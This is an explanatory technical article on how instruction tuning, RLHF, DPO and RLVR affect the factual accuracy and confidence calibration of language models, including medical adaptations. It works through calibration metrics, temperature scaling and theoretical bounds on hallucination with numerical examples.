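# How Instruction Tuning and Human Feedback Affect the Factual Accuracy and Calibration of Language Models, Including Models Adapted to Medicine

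## How a pretrained model becomes an assistant, and how accuracy and confidence are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers fit the network to an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that people prefer.

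That recipe trains the model to be helpful as people judge it. It does not directly train two other properties, the truth of the model's statements and the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Both matter to a doctor who asks about a drug interaction, because she may act on a wrong answer given with high confidence but can look the matter up if the model's confidence is low. Developers also adapt language models to medicine and other professions by training them further on the texts and tasks of the field. This extra training may preserve or change the effects of post-training.

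### From next-token prediction to following instructions

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a passage. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its billions of numerical parameters, to reduce the average loss.

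Nothing in this loss refers to instructions. A base model that receives the line "What are the symptoms of anaemia?" may well continue with four more exam questions, since a list of exam questions is a plausible web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this mismatch and set out a three-step remedy, which earlier researchers had tried on narrower tasks such as summarisation. OpenAI applied it to the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. By OpenAI's own measurements, InstructGPT was mostly more truthful than GPT-3, and its training method became the template for later assistants.

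OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers to write good answers to prompts, some from its customers and others from the labellers themselves. It then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers. This step is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI made 16 passes through the data because labellers preferred the answers of models trained for longer, even though the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass.

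**A reward model.** Next, labellers saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. Nine ranked outputs yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a second network, which starts as a copy of an SFT model but has a final layer that outputs a single score in place of token probabilities. Training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a labeller would pick:

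$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so a single score has no absolute meaning and is not the probability that the answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training when it conflicted with other aims, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

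**Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model now writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it trained on. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

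$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (the "policy"), with weights $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
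- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of that score over prompts and over the answers that the policy produces.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability where the reference model put little.
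- $\beta$ sets the price of that divergence in units of reward.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.23. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.023 points of reward, so even a slightly higher reward for the first answer would outweigh it. InstructGPT's objective also includes a term, weighted by a coefficient $\gamma$, that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text. This term is meant to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks.

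Two later methods keep most of this structure. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a simple classification loss, so it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The KL constraint remains implicitly, because the loss compares the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named in *Tülu 3* (2024), keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct. RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs". Developers can also use the methods in sequence, as with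 the Tülu 3 models, which went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

### Routes to a medical model

Nearly all medical models start as general ones. Some developers take a base model, continue pretraining it with the same next-token loss on medical papers, textbooks and guidelines, and then instruction-tune it so that it can answer questions. Others fine-tune a finished assistant on medical questions and answers. That assistant has already gone through its original developer's whole post-training, often on data that nobody outside the company has seen.

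With either method, the developer can update all the model's weights or train only a small number of added parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Learned prompts keep all the weights fixed and train only a short series of input vectors, which the software places in front of each question.

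The starting point matters a great deal for working out which training step caused an effect. Suppose a medical model turns out to be overconfident. If its developers built it from a finished assistant, the overconfidence may have been there before the model saw a single medical example. A comparison with the original base model would lump general post-training and medical training together. Each route needs its own control:

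| Route | Starting model | Comparison that isolates the medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | Base model | The same base model after the same instruction tuning, without the medical text |
| Fine-tuning on medical questions | Finished assistant | The assistant before fine-tuning |
| LoRA adapter or learned prompt | Either | The same model with the adapter or prompt removed |

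A control for light adaptation requires no extra training, because removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. For continued pretraining, researchers have to train a second model as the control. Without it, comparing the medical model with its base shows only the combined effect of medical text and instruction tuning.

General-purpose models raise the same difficulty. In a comparison of 70-billion-parameter models, Lambert and colleagues note that Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is already an assistant, while the others started from base models. Comparing Nemotron with the Llama base model would therefore measure the effects of Llama's earlier post-training as well as Nemotron's own. Lambert and colleagues also released versions of their own models from after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR), so other researchers can compare the stages.

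Assistants are designed to run with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's, while base models normally run without one. Comparing the two directly therefore varies both the training and the prompt format. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran each assistant both with and without its template, alongside the base model.

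### Accuracy, hallucination, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It is easy to compute for multiple-choice tests and harder for long answers, where a grader has to judge many separate statements. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support. Ouyang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for tasks such as summarisation in which the output should contain only information from the input. By that standard, a true statement is a hallucination if the source document doesn't contain it, and a summary that faithfully repeats the document's errors has no hallucinations.

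A model with lower accuracy can also hallucinate less, because it can decline to answer. A model that declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right has an accuracy of 54% and makes 6 false statements. A model that answers all 100 and gets 60 right has an accuracy of 60% but makes 40 false statements. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank the second model higher, though a hospital might prefer the first.

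Calibration concerns the confidence that comes with each answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. With a finite number of answers nobody can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

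Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

There are $n$ answers in $M$ bins. $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. The Brier score works without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ of each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

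$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

As an example, take 100 answers. The model gives 50 of them with confidence 0.9, and 35 of those are right. It gives the other 50 with confidence 0.6, and 30 of those are right. The high-confidence bin has an accuracy of 0.7, a gap of 0.2, and the low-confidence bin has an accuracy of 0.6, no gap at all. Each bin holds half the answers, so

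$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10.$$

For the Brier score, the 35 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.6, the 30 right answers contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is

$$0.35 + 12.15 + 4.80 + 7.20 = 24.5,$$

which gives a Brier score of 0.245. That is barely better than the 0.25 that a model would score by attaching a confidence of 0.5 to everything.

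Discrimination, as distinct from calibration, is the degree to which right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidences would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example the AUROC is about 0.55, so the confidences do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

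These measures respond differently to small changes in the example. If the model gave its 50 most confident answers a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of the answers would not change. If it gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65, its overall accuracy, the ECE would again be zero. But the AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the confidence scores would not help a doctor with time to check ten answers decide which ten to pick. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports Brier scores because they reflect both calibration and discrimination.

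ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins, which varies between papers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If 40 of the 50 answers at 0.6 had been right, confidence would have been 0.2 too low for that group and 0.2 too high for the other. ECE would then be 0.20 with the groups in separate bins, but zero with both in one bin. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

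ECE also depends on which answers are counted. Kadavath and colleagues count only the model's most likely option, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count every option of a multiple-choice question. Consider a model that always gives one of four options a probability of 0.9, splits the rest evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20 if only the chosen option counts and 0.10 if all four do. ECEs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, though comparisons within a paper are usually safe.

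### Ways to read a model's confidence

All these formulas take the confidence as given, and there are several ways to get one out of a language model.

The most direct measure of confidence is token confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer should appear. Token confidence is harder to interpret in free text because different wordings of the same answer divide the probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as answers to a question about the first president. A low probability for either wording may reflect the model's uncertainty about the fact or only the number of ways to phrase it.

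Kadavath and colleagues measure a model's confidence with P(True), which works for answers of any length or wording. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to the token "True". They also train a variant called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates, before the model answers, whether it will get the question right.

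Verbalised confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for instance, offer seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and convert them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. This is the only kind of confidence that ordinary chatbot users normally see, and researchers can collect it from commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

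To measure semantic confidence, researchers ask the model the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and calculate the share that agree. If seven out of ten replies name Canberra, in whatever words, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes many times more computing than generating a single answer, and it requires a reliable way to decide when two replies mean the same thing.

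These methods can give quite different confidence figures for the same model. If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of three wordings of the same answer, its token confidence in any one wording is 0.3, but its semantic confidence is around 0.9. Token confidence can be the higher figure when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing a lettered answer. The reasoning largely determines the choice, so the probability of the final letter may be close to 1. A second run might lead to a different letter, also with a probability close to 1, and only repeated sampling would reveal the disagreement.

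P(True) and verbalised confidence differ from token confidence because they come from different prompts. The probability of "True" after a proposed answer and the probability of the answer after the question are separate predictions, and they need not agree. A written "90%" is also predicted text, and it depends on how people write about certainty as well as on any information in the model about whether the answer is right. A claim that a training step "harms calibration" is therefore incomplete without the confidence measure used.

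### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for miscalibrated token confidence is temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes as arguably the most common calibration method. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ first:

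$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)^{(k)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of logits, $k$ runs over the options and $\hat{q}$ is the new confidence. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, values above 1 flatten the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. On a question with two options, $T = 2$ turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's choice, and with it the accuracy, remains the same. Guo and colleagues find $T$ by minimising the average negative log-probability of the correct answers on a held-out set of questions, with the network's weights fixed. (The "temperature" setting that users of language models may know is the same division, but its purpose there is to make generated text more or less varied.)

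A single temperature may not correct every confidence level. Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier example came from two-option questions. A temperature of about 2.6 would lower the overconfident answers from 0.9 to the correct 0.7, but it would also lower the well-calibrated ones from 0.6 to 0.54, so the ECE would fall only from 0.10 to 0.03. The AUROC would not change, because dividing by $T$ leaves two-option answers in the same order of confidence. The method of Guo and colleagues also depends on the held-out questions resembling those the model will later face, so a temperature fitted on general trivia may be wrong for clinical questions.

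## What the training objectives predict

Pretraining and instruction tuning minimise a loss on example text, while RLHF maximises a reward. These objectives are simple enough that researchers can predict how each should affect a model's confidence and truthfulness before measuring any model.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Suppose a base model answers a large set of two-option questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 60% of them right. Its average loss is

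$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

If the model had given the same answers with a confidence of 0.6, its loss would have been 0.673, the lowest possible with a single confidence for every answer. It could make this improvement without learning anything new about the questions. Pretraining adjusts a model many times to reduce its loss, so a well-trained model should already have made this improvement.

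This argument applies almost directly to multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single token. It is harder to apply to free text, because a reply that names Paris can open with many different words, and the model never outputs its total confidence in Paris as a number. To lower that confidence, the model has to shift its next-token probabilities from the first word onwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) works out when the argument should still hold.

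A function $B$ sorts every possible reply into a class, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The confidence $c$ is the total probability of the most likely class, which is the semantic confidence defined earlier. A rule $\tau$ adjusts the model by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every confidence level. The adjusted model multiplies the probability of every reply in the most likely class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. For example, lowering a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 requires $\tau(0.7) \approx -0.44$. A model is *locally loss-optimal* if no rule of this kind reduces its average loss.

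The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is that, for any model, any $B$ and any distribution of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. A short calculation shows why. Apply a rule at a very small strength, and the loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\big],$$

where $a$ is 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. If accuracy equals confidence at every level, this rate is zero for every rule, and because the loss is convex in the strength of the adjustment, no stronger version helps either. If accuracy falls short of confidence at some level, a rule that acts only at that level, with a negative $\tau$, lowers the loss.

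This equivalence has been proved, but it doesn't show that real base models are loss-optimal. To argue that they are, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They call this assumption plausible and cite a proof of a weaker statement. The assumption also has to hold separately for each set of test questions, because a model could be optimal on its pretraining text as a whole and still be miscalibrated on a subject such as cardiology.

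The argument also requires that these adjustments be easy to learn. To make a Paris-type answer less likely from the first word, the network needs some estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely it is to give Paris as the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a network has such estimates at every point in its reply, a small additional circuit can turn the original next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would find it.

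Researchers can test this condition without an answer key by training a small LoRA adapter to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers will be distributed. The model should pass this test on simple recall questions. It will often fail on mathematics problems that it solves through written reasoning, because the final answer depends on working it has not yet produced. A base model that passed the test on familiar kinds of question but was badly miscalibrated on them would be evidence against the theory. The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues mostly matched their predictions.

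Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument extends to it, but only if the loss on new examples is close to its minimum. OpenAI made 16 passes through InstructGPT's demonstrations, well beyond that point, which weakens the prediction for models trained that way. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise different objectives, so the theory does not predict calibration after them, although it does not rule it out.

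### Why a calibrated base model still makes errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must produce many false statements. The proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It uses a classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If half of the arbitrary facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about half of the true statements of this kind in future text would be ones the model has never seen.

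A model that matches the text in aggregate gives roughly that much probability to unseen statements. But it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In simplified form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over training sets:

$$H \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H_{\text{all}}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

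- $H$ is the rate at which the model generates hallucinations.
- $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by $n$, the number of documents.
- $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities for pieces of information depart from their frequency in real text.
- $|F|$ and $|H_{\text{all}}|$ are the numbers of possible facts and possible falsehoods.

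Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no errors, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their model also generates text without a prompt.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. It relates generating answers to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate in generating answers is then at least about twice its error rate in judging them, minus some corrections. Errors in judging can arise because facts are rare or because the model is poorly suited to the task, such as when it has to count the letters in a word but receives the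 word as multi-letter tokens.

For arbitrary facts their bound is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once with an actual answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The last term, $\delta$, is a form of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to its high-probability answers with the frequency of those same answers in the training text.

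Take birthdays, and suppose that 20% of the examples are of this one-off kind. Each question has 364 wrong dates. With 100 million examples and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the bound is about

$$0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - 0.01 = 0.17,$$

so the model gives a false date at least 17% of the time, even though it learned from text without a single wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss as one scales the probability of the high-probability answers up or down. At a minimum of the loss that slope is zero. This is the reasoning of Nakkiran and colleagues again, with a single coarse adjustment in place of a whole family.

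If a developer wants false birthdays in only 2% of replies and the other numbers stay the same, $\delta$ has to rise to at least 0.16. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about obscure people would reduce false birthdays, and it would raise $\delta$ because people seldom write that in the pretraining text. Post-training can therefore reduce hallucination while worsening calibration, so a drop in calibration afterward does not by itself show that the model has become less truthful.

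That consequence does not necessarily extend to ECE, which measures something different from $\delta$. For example, an assistant could decline every question it would probably get wrong and answer the rest with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. Its replies would differ greatly from the pretraining text, so its $\delta$ may be large, but its ECE on the questions it answers would be zero. These theorems therefore do not imply that post-training must worsen the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and Vempala reprint curves in which GPT-4's multiple-choice calibration worsened after reinforcement learning and describe them as consistent with their account, but they note that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof.

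The theorems also do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". The bound also does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala include the titles of published articles among these facts, so invented references presumably have some other cause, such as limited model capacity. By the same logic, a model should be much less likely to hallucinate the standard dose of a common drug than a detail from a single case report.

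The bounds are mathematically proven, but their assumptions may not describe real text. A base model with a small $\delta$ would show that they don't if its error rate on arbitrary facts were far below the share of one-off facts. This would be easiest to test with invented facts that each have a single fixed wording, since Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring their kind of calibration on ordinary text may be intractable.

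### Imitating answers that the model does not know

Instruction tuning may add errors of its own. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. A pretrained model already contains many facts, with varying degrees of certainty, and a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to turn them into answers. If a labeller writes a correct answer for which the model has no basis, the model learns little about that fact but learns to reply with a specific claim whether or not it has any information. If the labeller instead writes "I don't know" when the model does contain the fact, the model learns to withhold facts it has. Labellers cannot reliably avoid both mistakes because they do not know which facts the model contains. Developers face the same problem when they train a small model on a larger model's answers.

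The training loss is consistent with this account. Suppose the demonstrations include thousands of obscure birthdays, which the labellers looked up, and never an "I don't know". When asked about another obscure person, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each date a probability of about 1/365 and "I don't know" a probability near zero. Its semantic confidence is then calibrated, since each date is right about once in 365 times. But the user sees a single date, stated without any hedge, that is almost always wrong. Instruction tuning could therefore leave calibration intact and still increase the number of false statements, which is the reverse of the trade-off in the Kalai papers.

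Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a solution because its reward applies to answers the model itself produces. If the reward is highest for a confident right answer, lower for a hedged right answer and zero for declining, and a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty, the best policy is to hedge or decline when the chance of being right is low. This requires the reward to depend on whether the answer is right, which human raters often cannot judge.

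The argument assumes that the network has a usable internal signal of what it knows, and that behavior learned on one set of questions carries over to others. The P(IK) results of Kadavath and colleagues give some support to the first assumption. The argument would be much weaker if fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts caused no more errors on *other* questions than fine-tuning on familiar ones, and researchers have since run experiments that compare the two.

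### What the RLHF objective does to confidence

Unlike next-token training, RLHF has an optimum that depends on what people reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by rearranging the objective. For a single prompt $x$, and with the KL penalty written out, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

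The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum over all answers $Z(x)$ and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

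Small values of $\beta$ make that factor very large. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another and the reference model gives the two equal probability, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues therefore expect the model to be highly confident on almost every question, regardless of its accuracy. Even a $\beta$ of 1 would not generally reproduce the raters' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the reference model's probabilities still multiply the result.

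The effect on calibration is easiest to see when the reward rises with the log-probability of an answer. If $r = \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus a constant, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta},$$

which is the old distribution raised to a power. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and is calibrated, so that on questions like this the first answer is right 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2.5. The powers are 0.279, 0.049 and 0.003, and after rescaling the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. The first answer is still right 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 24 percentage points without having lost any accuracy.

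There is some evidence that human ratings behave this way. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 6,874 pairs of replies from a rating dataset, each pair answering the same prompt and having equal correctness scores. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the reply that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. The paper calculated log-probability per token, not for whole replies, so its estimates are better evidence of the effect's direction than of the exponent's size.

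Overconfidence doesn't require biased raters, though. Suppose a perfect grader awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot tell apart a group of questions on which three answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so that their average rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives them probabilities of 0.975, 0.024 and 0.001. Always giving the most likely answer earns the most reward, and only the KL penalty stops the model from doing so. RLVR uses this type of reward.

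### When a temperature can undo the damage

Temperature scaling can undo the effect of raising probabilities to a power. Dividing the logits by 2.5 raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and renormalizes, which turns 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01 (before rounding) back into exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The original probabilities can be recovered because raising them to a power loses no calibration information. This would explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct an RLHF model's multiple-choice confidence by adjusting a single temperature.

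Other rewards change the probabilities in ways that raising them to a power cannot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a reward model that learns to favor confident phrasing because it is trained on a base model's outputs, in which confident phrasing and correct answers go together. Suppose the second answer in the example is worded more assertively and earns an extra 0.14 points of reward as a result. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies its probability by about 4 before rescaling, and it overtakes the first answer. Adjusting the temperature cannot correct this, because temperature never changes the order of the options.

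| Reward | Resulting probabilities | Can one temperature restore 0.6, 0.3, 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with log-probability, exponent 2.5 | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 | Yes, exactly, with $T = 2.5$ |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.975, 0.024, 0.001 | Only roughly: the first two answers need $T \approx 5.3$, the last two $T \approx 2.8$ |
| Bonus for the assertive second answer | 0.313, 0.635, 0.052 | No, the order has changed |

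An assertiveness bonus can also change how a model words its answers without changing which answers it gives. If the reference model writes "certainly" in 20% of its replies and "I think" in the rest, a bonus of 0.3 points for "certainly" raises the share of replies containing it to 83% at $\beta = 0.1$. If that bonus applies equally to right and wrong answers, semantic confidence might hardly change while verbalised confidence becomes much less informative about whether an answer is correct.

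Slocum and colleagues stress that raising the temperature may not restore the original probabilities of long answers, because the optimum raises the probability of a *whole answer* to a power, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time. For example, if one answer has probability 0.6 and two others, which share a first word, have 0.2 each, squaring and rescaling gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. A token-level temperature of 2 then gives 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 instead of the original values. Over hundreds of tokens, the mismatch can be severe. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO-trained model to 1.4, one of its two-sentence stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words.

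All of this describes an optimum that real training may not reach. Developers stop runs early, and a network cannot fit every prompt separately, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The account would have little practical value if RLHF at a low $\beta$ regularly left token confidence unchanged. The simpler version, in which RLHF only sharpens the old distribution, makes the stricter prediction that a temperature fitted on one set of questions should also work on others.

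### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores none. Guessing is never worse than abstaining under this grading, however low the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

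They propose to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. At $t = 0.75$ it costs 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which does not match their formula). With that target, a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6.

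Penalties for wrong answers are not new, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence target, so that the same model can answer freely at a low target and cautiously at a high one. They also want the targets in mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test will have little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing. They want models to show *behavioural calibration*, which means answering when confidence is at least the target $t$ and otherwise saying "I don't know". Researchers can check this from accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

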